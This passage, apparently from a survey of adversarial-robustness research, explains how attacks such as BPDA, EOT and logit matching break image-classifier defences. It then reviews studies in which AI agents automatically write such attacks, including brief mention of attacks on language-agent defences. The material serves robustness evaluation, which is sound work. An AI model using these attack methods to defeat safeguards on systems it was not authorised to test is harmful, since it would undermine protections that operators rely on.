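### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A *shattered gradient* is missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no usable derivative. Buckman, Roy and colleagues, in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced each pixel value with a row of digits showing which thresholds it exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the slope there is zero, but just above 0.70 another digit flips. The paper reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attack its authors knew, up from a previous best of 50.00%.

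To see how an attacker gets around this, write the defended classifier as f(g(x)), where g is the added step and f is an ordinary network. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L is

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big)=J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The matrix J_g holds the slopes of g, which measure how much each output value changes when each input value changes. For thermometer encoding, these slopes are zero almost everywhere, so the whole product is zero there too. The other factor, the gradient of the ordinary network, does not have this problem.

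In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker picks a smooth function h that behaves roughly like g. The forward pass, which computes the prediction, still runs g. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, replaces the derivative of g with that of h and keeps the other factor unchanged.

The simplest stand-in is the identity function, h(x) = x. Its matrix of slopes has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it drops out of the formula:

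$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big)\approx\nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker runs the picture through g, takes the network's gradient at the result, and applies it to the original picture. This works well if g returns something close to its input and if raising a pixel in the input tends to raise the same pixel in the output. Rounding meets both conditions. Its slope is zero at nearly every point, but when the input rises by 100 levels, the output also rises by about 100.

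Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10, and the network misclassifies a picture once one particular pixel exceeds 103. The loss rises by 0.3 for each level the pixel increases. The pixel starts at 100, and an attack can change it by at most 8 levels, in steps of 2.

| Step | Pixel value | Rounded value | True slope | BPDA slope | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
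| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 | right |
| 1 | 102 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 | right |
| 2 | 104 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 | right |
| 3 | 106 | 110 | 0 | 0.3 | wrong |

Ordinary PGD never leaves 100 because the true slope is zero. BPDA keeps climbing and succeeds at the third step.

The example also shows why the forward pass must use the real defence. An attacker who left out the rounding would stop at 104, which fools the undefended network but rounds back to 100. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend. BPDA's gradients are only approximate, so it often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients.

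Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding by replacing each sudden jump in the encoding with a ramp. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0% for the encoding alone, and from 80% to 30% for the version that also used adversarial training. That 30% is lower than the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding. Buckman and colleagues had generated their training examples with their own attack for encoded inputs, and because that attack was weak, the network never learned to resist a strong one. Mądry and colleagues had already found a more extreme case, in which a network trained on examples from a one-step attack scored 90.9% against that attack and 0.0% against PGD.

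### Stochastic gradients and EOT

In this study, a *stochastic gradient* is one that changes from run to run because the defence makes random choices. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence that resizes each ImageNet picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible patterns.

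Xie and colleagues combined their method with an adversarially trained network, and this version came second out of 107 defences in a public competition. The organisers tested every defence on the same adversarial pictures, from 156 attacks, so the pictures weren't tailored to this one. Xie and colleagues also tried attacks that took the randomness into account, building examples to fool 21 fixed patterns at once. The strongest of these reduced one network's accuracy to 32.8%. They thought an attack on every possible pattern would be "computationally impossible".

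The random patterns stopped these attacks because the adversarial examples fitted particular positions too closely. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues allowed only four positions, one pixel apart. An iterative attack tuned to three of them reduced accuracy at those three to 0.9%, but accuracy at the fourth was still 97.2%.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) searches for inputs with a high average loss over the random choices. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues invented it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) for physical objects, which may be photographed from any angle. They 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

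Let t be a random transformation that the defence picks with probability p_t. The average loss is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)))\big]=\sum_t p_t\,\nabla_x L\big(f(t(x))\big)\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x))\big)$$

The middle expression is an average, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws t₁, …, t_k. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The attacker makes fresh draws at every step and never has to go through all 12,528 patterns. The formula requires that the probabilities p_t don't depend on the picture x, which is true here. Otherwise changing x would also change p_t, and the formula would need another term.

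Suppose a defence leaves the picture where it is or shifts it one pixel left or right, each with probability 1/3. The shift changes which of the network's weights apply to a given pixel, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel depends on the shift.

| Shift | Slope per level | Loss change if the pixel rises by 8 | Loss change if it falls by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +3 | +24 | −24 |
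| left | −2 | −16 | +16 |
| right | −4 | −32 | +32 |
| average | −1 | −8 | +8 |

An attacker who ignores the shifts raises the pixel, which helps the attack in one case and hurts it in the other two. The average slope is −1, so EOT lowers the pixel. A single random draw would give the wrong direction a third of the time, and an average of 30 draws about 3% of the time.

EOT reduced the accuracy of the random resizing and padding defence from 32.8% to 0.0%. The attack used a bound of about 8 levels, while Xie and colleagues' strongest attack had used 10. Athalye and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, which favoured the defence.

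Attackers need both BPDA and EOT to break some defences. The strongest input transformations in the table randomly drop pixels and restore them, or rebuild the picture from patches of clean images. These operations are random and have no usable derivative. "Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" reported more than 60% accuracy and described the attacker's ignorance of the random choices as crucial. BPDA and EOT together reduced the accuracy to 0%.

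### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defence that runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output into the next run, behaves like one extremely deep network. The chain rule computes its gradient by multiplying a long series of derivatives, so the gradient can become extremely small (*vanish*) or extremely large (*explode*). If each of 100 stages multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold.

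PixelDefend (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) has this problem. A generative model goes through the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture one by one, replacing each with the most likely value within 16 levels of the original, given the values already chosen. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned picture. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy against attacks bounded at 8 levels, or 70% when they combined the method with an adversarially trained classifier.

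Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system by computing gradients through the entire cleaning process, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original pictures unchanged. The attack also took about 10 hours to process 100 pictures. The researchers saw this as evidence that adversarial examples against the full system were hard to find, but they invited others to try.

An attack that returns its input unchanged hasn't searched for an adversarial example, so its failure is almost no evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues avoided backpropagating through the long chain by using BPDA, which runs the cleaning process on the forward pass and skips it on the backward pass. This reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. Uesato and colleagues also reduced it below 10%, using a very different, gradient-free attack. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network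 did not make the network more robust.

*Reparameterisation* also avoids differentiating through a long chain of computation. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), where h produces only pictures that the defence g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The defended classifier's output is then f(h(z)), and the attacker can take gradients with respect to z without going through g.

Defense-GAN replaces each picture with the nearest one that its generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues always found an adversarial example among the pictures the model can produce, though the changes were nearly one and a half times as large as those needed against an undefended classifier. A perfect Defense-GAN would have left these examples unchanged, and the classifier would have misclassified them. In practice, the search for the nearest picture is imperfect, so Defense-GAN changed them slightly,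 which was often enough to make the attack fail. An attack using BPDA then succeeded 45% of the time, so Defense-GAN is the defence counted as partially broken. It isn't clear how much a better attack would raise that rate.

### Warning signs of a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack failed because its search was flawed, rather than because the model is robust. Each result contradicts something that must hold if the attack is searching properly.

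| Warning sign | Why it points to a bad attack |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck. |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | A white-box attacker has all the same information and more. The extra information, mainly the gradients, must be misleading. |
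| Attacks with no bound succeed less than 100% of the time | With no bound, the attacker could replace a ship with a frog. Adversarial examples certainly exist, so the attack is missing them. |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | A directed search should beat trying 100,000 or more random points. |
| A larger bound doesn't raise the success rate | The larger region contains the smaller one, so every earlier success is still available. |

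Several of these signs were visible in the original papers. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack took a single step and left 32.8% accuracy, while two iterative attacks left 62.9% and 81.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the iterative attacks were designed to find small changes and didn't use the same bound. Buckman and colleagues reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made on another network. An attack with no bound succeeded less than 5% of the time against Defense-GAN's strongest model.

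The signs later helped to correct the study itself. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reported that the 2018 attack had been run on a faulty implementation of this defence. The defence randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero, usually small ones, and averages the outputs of many runs. Carlini's implementation left out the averaging, so he had to set fewer values to zero than the method prescribes to keep clean accuracy at about 83%, which weakened the defence.

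Against the correct version, the 2018 attack reached its chosen wrong label less than half the time, even after 10,000 iterations. EOT may have worked poorly here because the probability of keeping a value depends on the image, which breaks the condition given above. Dhillon and Carlini then tested the defended network on adversarial examples made on the undefended one. These succeeded 70% of the time, more often than the 2018 attack, although they were made with less information. This result led them to try BPDA, with pruning in the forward pass but not the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

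The original conclusion held, but for two years it was based on a faulty test. Dhillon and Carlini found the mistake only because both sides had published their code. They also warn that BPDA often makes an attack worse, since it follows a gradient known to be wrong.

A defence that shows no warning signs isn't necessarily robust. Athalye and colleagues say their list of signs may not cover every case of masked gradients.

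### What held up

Two of the nine defences kept their claimed accuracy. Both were forms of adversarial training, which changes a network's parameters but adds nothing that would block gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network below the claimed figure of about 47%. Their attacks often succeeded on individual pictures, as expected at that accuracy. The original evaluation of the network had already tested for all five warning signs.

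Cascade adversarial training survived re-evaluation because its original claim was modest. The paper reported 16% accuracy under a strong iterative attack at a bound of about 4 levels, where the network of Mądry and colleagues scores over 70%. A weak defence can therefore survive re-evaluation if it was tested honestly in the first place.

Athalye and colleagues noted two limits of adversarial training. It was hard to apply to ImageNet, though researchers have since done so, and training against one type of change to the input gives only limited protection against others.

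### Where the identity stand-in fails

*PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a defence that cleans pictures with a generative model, still uses BPDA with the identity function for its white-box attacks. But newer cleaning methods can change a picture far more than rounding or PixelDefend does. Diffusion purifiers add random noise to the picture and then use a generative model to remove the noise, which redraws some of the details.

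In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared how several purifiers change a clean image. They found that blurring filters and JPEG compression returned nearly the same image, while diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes. They argue that the identity function's gradients therefore no longer match those of a diffusion purifier.

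They also measured attack success rates at a bound of 4/255. They generated the adversarial examples against a fast diffusion purifier and tested them unchanged on other purifiers. One attack replaced the fast purifier's gradients with the identity, and the other used its real gradients. Both used EOT.

| Purifier | PGD on the classifier alone | Identity stand-in | Real gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
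| Mean filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion (diffusion) | 24.8% | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

On DiffPure, the identity attack failed about 84% of the time, but attacks using real gradients from a different purifier succeeded most of the time. The explanation fits the other diffusion purifiers less well. The identity attack did better on SSNI than on JPEG compression, so knowing that a defence uses diffusion isn't enough to predict whether BPDA will work. The test is also indirect, because the attacker never used the target purifier's own gradients.

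Before relying on the identity approximation, a tester can compare images before and after cleaning and look for the warning signs. Running the attack for longer does not replace these checks. *PurSAMERE* describes using up to 200 BPDA steps to compensate for the approximate gradient, which helps if the errors cancel out over many steps, but not if the approximation consistently gives the wrong direction.

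## Thirteen defences with weak adaptive tests, and attempts to automate the attacker

By 2020 most researchers accepted that a new defence needs an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading machine learning conferences and found that every one was less robust than its designers had claimed. Twelve of the thirteen design teams confirmed the results.

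"Nearly all" is a slight overstatement, since Tramèr and colleagues note that three of the thirteen papers contained no explicit adaptive analysis. The other ten are more instructive because their designers tried to break their own defences and failed. The successful attacks needed only well-known techniques, such as BPDA and EOT, so the fault lay in how the designers had used them.

### k-Winners-Take-All

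After each layer of an ordinary network, an *activation function* adjusts the layer's output values, often by setting the negative ones to zero. k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) instead keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 1 and a layer outputs 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0. The next layer receives 5.0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture turns the outputs into 4.9, 5.0 and 1.0, the next layer receives 0, 5.0 and 0, which is very different. The loss therefore stays roughly flat as the picture changes, then jumps. The designers wanted this effect because it makes gradients useless to an attacker.

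The designers tested the defence with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network. They considered the second method the strongest black-box attack, but it is often weak because two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally if they start training from different random parameters. The gradient attacks failed because a gradient describes only the flat stretch around the current picture, not the jumps at its edges. The designers didn't try attacks that search by querying the defended network itself.

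Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss fluctuated wildly, and adversarial examples seemed to turn up by chance. They then stopped relying on the gradient at a single point and worked with the average loss over the surrounding area:

$$\bar L(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)\big],\qquad \sigma=8/255$$

Averaging over a wide enough area recovers the overall slope of a staircase, even though each step is flat. The attack estimated this slope from 20,000 random points, taken in pairs on opposite sides of the picture, and repeated this 100 times. At a bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for the plain k-WTA network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training without k-WTA gives far higher accuracy under attack, so the new activation function made the network less robust.

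### ME-Net

ME-Net drops a large share of a picture's pixels at random and rebuilds the picture with *matrix estimation*, which fills in missing entries of a table of numbers from the ones that remain. It trains the classifier on rebuilt pictures and drops a new random set of pixels each time it classifies a picture.

ME-Net's designers knew that Athalye and colleagues had already broken similar defences. They used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in, restarted the attack many times, and tried several black-box attacks. They also designed two adaptive attacks. One found a damaging change to the rebuilt picture and applied it to the original, and the other restricted the BPDA gradient to broad patterns in the image. Both did clearly worse than PGD with plain BPDA, so the designers should have realised that they had adapted the attack badly.

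The main omission from the designers' attack was EOT. The attack computed each gradient from a single random pattern of missing pixels, and restarting it doesn't fix this, because every restart also uses one pattern per gradient. Tramèr and colleagues kept BPDA but averaged the gradient over 40 random patterns at each step.

| ME-Net version | BPDA alone | BPDA with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35% | 15% |
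| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The same network design scores over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net again made the network less robust. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was probably too weak.

Some of the remaining 15% accuracy seems to reflect real robustness. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the dropping and rebuilding steps and attacked only the classifier, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, even though it hadn't been adversarially trained. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made it somewhat robust.

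### The Odds Are Odd

The Odds Are Odd is a detector, which tries to reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. Its designers assumed that random noise affects adversarial examples more than genuine pictures. Let y be the label that the network predicts and zᵢ the logit of another class i. The detector measures how much noise reduces the lead of y over i:

$$\text{drop}_i=\big[z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

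It rejects the picture if the drop exceeds a threshold for any class. With made-up numbers and a threshold of 2, the detector might see the following:

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine picture | 6 | 5 | 1 | accepted |
| PGD example | 36 | 10 | 26 | rejected |
| Example with the smallest possible change | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | rejected |
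| Example imitating a genuine picture | 6 | 5 | 1 | accepted |

The detector catches two kinds of attack for opposite reasons. PGD raises the network's confidence in the wrong label as far as it can, which gives that label an abnormally large lead over the others. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the label back.

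The designers' adaptive attack combined PGD with EOT, which accounted for the randomness but left the attack's goal unchanged. The wrong label now survived noise, but PGD still pushed up the confidence in it, so its lead without noise remained suspicious.

Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. They took a genuine picture x_t from another class and altered x until its logits matched:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

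This *logit matching* always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. With EOT added to the matching goal, the detector's catch rate fell to 0%, below its false alarm rate on genuine pictures. The original paper claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at the same bound. If rejected examples count as successes for the defence, its robust accuracy fell from about 71% to 0%.

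The attack may work less well on adversarially trained classifiers, because matching logits is difficult against them. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would perform with such a classifier.

### Turning a Weakness into a Strength

Another detector, from a paper subtitled "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", relies on a similar idea. It accepts a picture only if random noise barely changes the prediction and a built-in PGD attack can change the label within a few steps. Genuine pictures usually pass both tests. A high-confidence adversarial example passes the noise test but takes too many steps to change, while one close to the decision boundary changes quickly but fails the noise test.

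The designers' adaptive attack tried to satisfy every condition at once with a loss made of four terms:

$$L=\lambda L_1+L_2+L_3+L_4$$

L₁ was meant to fool the classifier, L₂ to keep the prediction stable under noise, and L₃ and L₄ to make the label easy to change in a single step. Balancing even two such terms usually takes careful tuning, and this loss had four with one adjustable weight. L₃ and L₄ also contain a gradient step, which makes them hard to differentiate, so the designers used BPDA for those terms. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that L₁ dominated and that the other terms hardly affected the result.

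In the original paper, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time at one bound with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss based on the difference between logits. These losses usually give results within a few points of each other, and the gap led to the discovery that the code omitted the sign operation from PGD. Each step was therefore proportional to the gradient. Cross-entropy gradients can be 100,000 times smaller on confident predictions than on uncertain ones, so the attack barely changed images that the model classified confidently. The designers said the omission was intentional. The detector used the same version of PGD to count steps, so standard PGD would probably have improved both the defence and the attack.

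The successful attack had no combined loss at all. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of standard PGD to get a high-confidence adversarial example x′ and then searched the straight line between it and the original picture:

$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x$$

Tramèr and colleagues used a binary search between the original image and x′ to find a point that passed both tests. They moved towards the original if a point kept its label under noise but took too many steps to change, and towards x′ if noise changed its label. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the examples. They give no single robust accuracy from the original paper to compare with these figures.

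Their first version had checked 1,000 evenly spaced points and sometimes failed, because α had to be smaller than 0.0001. The cause was easy to find because the attack was so simple.

### Why the original tests were weak

The remaining defences failed for similar reasons. The six below all had a measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the bounds vary.

| Defence | Earlier accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack | Main problem with the earlier test |
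|---|---|---|---|
| A new training loss (*Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy*) | 24% | under 0.5% | attacked with a loss that didn't suit the network |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | rounding errors spoiled the gradients |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48.4% | 0% | 10 iterations |
| EMPIR, a vote among low-precision networks | 13.5% (at a larger bound) | 1.5% | no explicit adaptive analysis, and 40 iterations |
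| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% | averaged the results of failed attacks |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | the loss could rise without fooling the classifier |

**Needlessly complex attacks.** Every attack by Tramèr and colleagues was simpler than the one in the original paper. Simplicity helped even when the defence was complicated. One defence, a generative classifier, used three networks, computed each class's score from four terms, and added a detector. Only one term differed much between classes, and an ordinary PGD attack on that term reduced accuracy below 5%. Another attack, which copied the internal features of a picture from another class, also got past the detector every time on CIFAR-10.

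**Attacking parts separately.** ME-Net attacked the rebuilt picture and relied on the change carrying over to the original. Mixup Inference, which blends each input with several random pictures and averages the logits, made a similar mistake. It ran several PGD attacks and averaged the resulting changes, but averaging failed attacks rarely gives a good one. Tramèr and colleagues took gradients through the blending at every step, which left 43.9% accuracy, almost the same as the undefended network's 42.5%. A third paper, on a defence that compresses pictures with a Fourier-type transform, only tested examples made on the undefended classifier. The whole defence is differentiable, and an existing attack fooled it by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

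An attack on a single component can still work if that component determines the outcome, as with the generative classifier. The tester has to find out which components matter and then check the result on the complete defence.

Most of the robustness claimed for Ensemble Diversity came from stopping the PGD attack too early. The defence trains several networks to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes, and nothing in it should mask gradients. Making PGD's steps three times larger reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the iterations to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 iterations reduced it to 10%. Running the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%, and a different kind of attack reduced it to 0%.

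**A loss that doesn't measure success.** Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector for each class, and in one version the detector with the highest score gives the label. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the right class scores 5 and two wrong ones score 2 and 1. Raising every score by 3 gives 8, 5 and 4. The attack's loss has gone from 2 to 5, but the label is still right. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a wrong class t and maximised its lead:

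$$h_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}h_i(x')$$

Here hᵢ is the score from the detector for class i. This quantity is positive exactly when the classifier predicts t, so increasing it always helps the attack. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the attack for every wrong class. They had expected this defence to hold up, since its designers "seemed to have done everything right". A single badly chosen loss had made the error look 18 percentage points lower than it was.

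The thirteenth defence was a detector for speech recognition. Its designers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording, which was one of the warning signs from 2018. Tramèr and colleagues' attack succeeded every time, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended system.

### The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated

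Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people must design them by hand for each defence. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. They also argued that anyone who knows an attack in advance can build a non-robust defence that stops it, as k-WTA stops ordinary PGD.

They pointed to AutoAttack as evidence. It had been run on four of the thirteen defences and had only partly broken two that they broke completely. k-WTA was probably one of these, since AutoAttack left it with 18.50% accuracy. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors. The ME-Net results support them less. Croce and Hein's standard attack for random defences left an adversarially trained network from Yang and colleagues, ME-Net's designers, with 26.3% accuracy, while the hand-made attack left 32%. The two teams may not have tested exactly the same network,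 but the standard attack was clearly competitive.

The argument is strong against any fixed attack but weaker against a program that examines a defence and then chooses or writes an attack, because the defender can't just prepare for one known method. The study's own results also suggest that such a program could do quite well. If every break used known techniques, much of the work lay in choosing and combining them, and a computer can try many combinations.

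### Adaptive AutoAttack

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a program to do this. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches over three sets of choices taken from earlier adaptive attacks:

- **The attack and its settings.** The tool can choose among eight attacks, including PGD, APGD, FAB and Square Attack. It can also use random starts, repeat an attack or average gradients with EOT.
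- **Changes to the network.** It can remove a layer whose input and output have the same size, or apply BPDA to it. The stand-in for BPDA can be the identity function or a small network trained to imitate the layer.
- **The loss.** It can aim for any wrong label or a particular one, use logits or probabilities, and choose among several formulas, including logit matching.

The tool first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It runs APGD with each possible BPDA replacement and then with each removable layer taken out. It uses the altered network only to make adversarial examples, and counts an example only if it also fools the original network.

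The program then searches for a sequence of attacks, each aimed at the pictures that the previous ones failed to break. Testing every combination in full would take too long, so it tries many candidate attacks on a small sample of pictures, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats until one attack is left. It uses a statistical model of the earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. When two attacks break the same number of pictures in a small sample, the program ranks them by the loss they reach.

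On 10 of 24 defended models, the tool found 3.0 to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, it did about as well or slightly better. The search could also find attacks that an expert might overlook. In one case, an old attack worked against a detector because the attack was weak.

This is good evidence that a program can do part of the adaptation. However, the tool can only combine components that people have given it, so it can't find a loss outside its list, such as one built around a new kind of detector, even if a defence calls for it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they automated the trial and error but not the invention of new attacks, which they considered beyond fully automatic methods at the time.

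### AutoAdvExBench

Language models can write code, so an AI agent isn't limited to a list of components. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents could break published defences on their own.

AutoAdvExBench started with 612,495 papers and used a simple text classifier, then a language model, to narrow these down to 1,652 that might propose a defence. Reading these by hand left 211 sufficiently different defences with public code. Most of the code wouldn't run even after several hours of work, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. The defences from 46 papers did run, which gave 51 implementations. The benchmark also includes 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which contains published defences rewritten to be short and clear.

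An agent receives the defence's code, a working way to run it, 1,000 images and a perturbation bound. It can use any method to alter the images, but must return all 1,000 within the bound. The agent breaks a defence if robust accuracy falls below half the clean accuracy. This score is easy to check because the tester only has to classify the returned images.

Simply asking a model to write an attack never worked, even with eight attempts. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that worked in four stages and could run code and read the errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code in this first study, got this far:

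| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on pictures and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Break it with an iterative attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had the defence running correctly. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. These are software problems, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent can design an adaptive attack.

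Other failures concerned the attack itself. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable operation with a gradient equal to the sum of the pixel values. The code ran, but the gradient was useless. The agent never found a way around obfuscated gradients that pointed in the wrong direction. Giving a model the published paper that had broken the defence didn't help much.

In the conference version a few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores:

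| Agent | Exercises broken | Research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did nearly equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research implementations. The exercises contain real defences with the same kinds of weakness, so the gap suggests that much of the difficulty is in understanding and running messy code. A test with only clean exercises would have overestimated what these agents could do.

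The 37% looks worse than it is because no attacker could reach 100% under the scoring rule. The benchmark includes several adversarially trained networks that are partly robust. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would count as unbroken even if an agent matched AutoAttack exactly.

Several of the thirteen defences from 2020 are also in the benchmark. In the first study, agents reduced the accuracy of k-WTA to 2.0% and of one implementation of Mixup Inference to 1.9%. They failed against the error-correcting codes, where the best attack left accuracy at 62.9%, and against Turning a Weakness into a Strength, where accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 36.4%. Tramèr and colleagues had broken the error-correcting codes using known methods. They removed two unstable operations and used a better loss.

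### What newer agents can do

The benchmark scores are too old to settle the question. In March 2026, the project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there don't appear to be published scores for 2026 models. Current agents are much better at fixing old code, so they would probably get past many of the early failures.

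The most relevant newer evidence comes from language models. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with access to more than 30 published attacks wrote stronger ones, mostly by recombining existing parts, and did much worse without the published attacks. The effectiveness of automated attackers still varies a lot between settings. *AutoDojo* (2026) recovered attack success against most but not all of the language-agent defences that had resisted fixed attacks, while *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence, found that the same attacker added little in its own setting.

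The 2020 claim was therefore too strong. Programs can adapt attacks to a defence, and they sometimes find much better ones than a fixed ensemble does. Tramèr and colleagues were right that no automatic tool reliably tests every defence thoroughly, but the original hand-made tests of the thirteen defences weren't thorough either. The agents in the first *AutoAdvExBench* study cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so running one alongside a hand-made attack is cheap. If the agent fails, the tester should check that it got the defence running and computed useful gradients before taking the failure as evidence of robustness.

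## Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that uses randomness

ME-Net put one random step in front of an ordinary network. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined randomly altered inputs with predictions from many layers of the network, and reported robust accuracies at or near the top of RobustBench without adversarial training. They checked for gradient masking and thought it very unlikely. Other researchers then used well-known techniques to reduce the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

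### How the defence works

The classifier receives several versions of each picture at once. For CIFAR-10, the defence makes copies at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, scales them all back to full size and stacks them into one input with 12 colour channels instead of 3. It also shifts each copy by up to three pixels, slightly changes its contrast and colour, and adds random noise to it before and after the scaling. The idea came from the small involuntary movements of the human eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of the same object.

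The defence also uses predictions from inside the network. Normally only the last layer produces a label, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the output of each earlier layer too. They found that an attack on the final label hardly affected most of the other layers. When an attack made the network label a dog as a car, the features in all but the last few layers still looked mostly like a dog's. A combination of layers is therefore harder to fool.

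A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. Let z_ℓc be the logit that layer ℓ gives to class c. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit, then each class's highest remaining value, and takes the k-th largest result for each class:

$$a_{\ell c}=z_{\ell c}-\max_j z_{\ell j},\qquad b_{\ell c}=a_{\ell c}-\max_m a_{mc},\qquad \mathrm{score}_c=k\text{-th largest of }b_{1c},b_{2c},\dots$$

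The released code uses k = 3. Suppose there are only three layers, k = 2, and an attacker has completely fooled layer C into predicting "frog" for a picture of a ship.

| | Ship | Frog | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A, logits | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer B, logits | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Layer C, logits | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Average | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Layer A after both subtractions | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Layer B after both subtractions | 0 | −3 | 0 |
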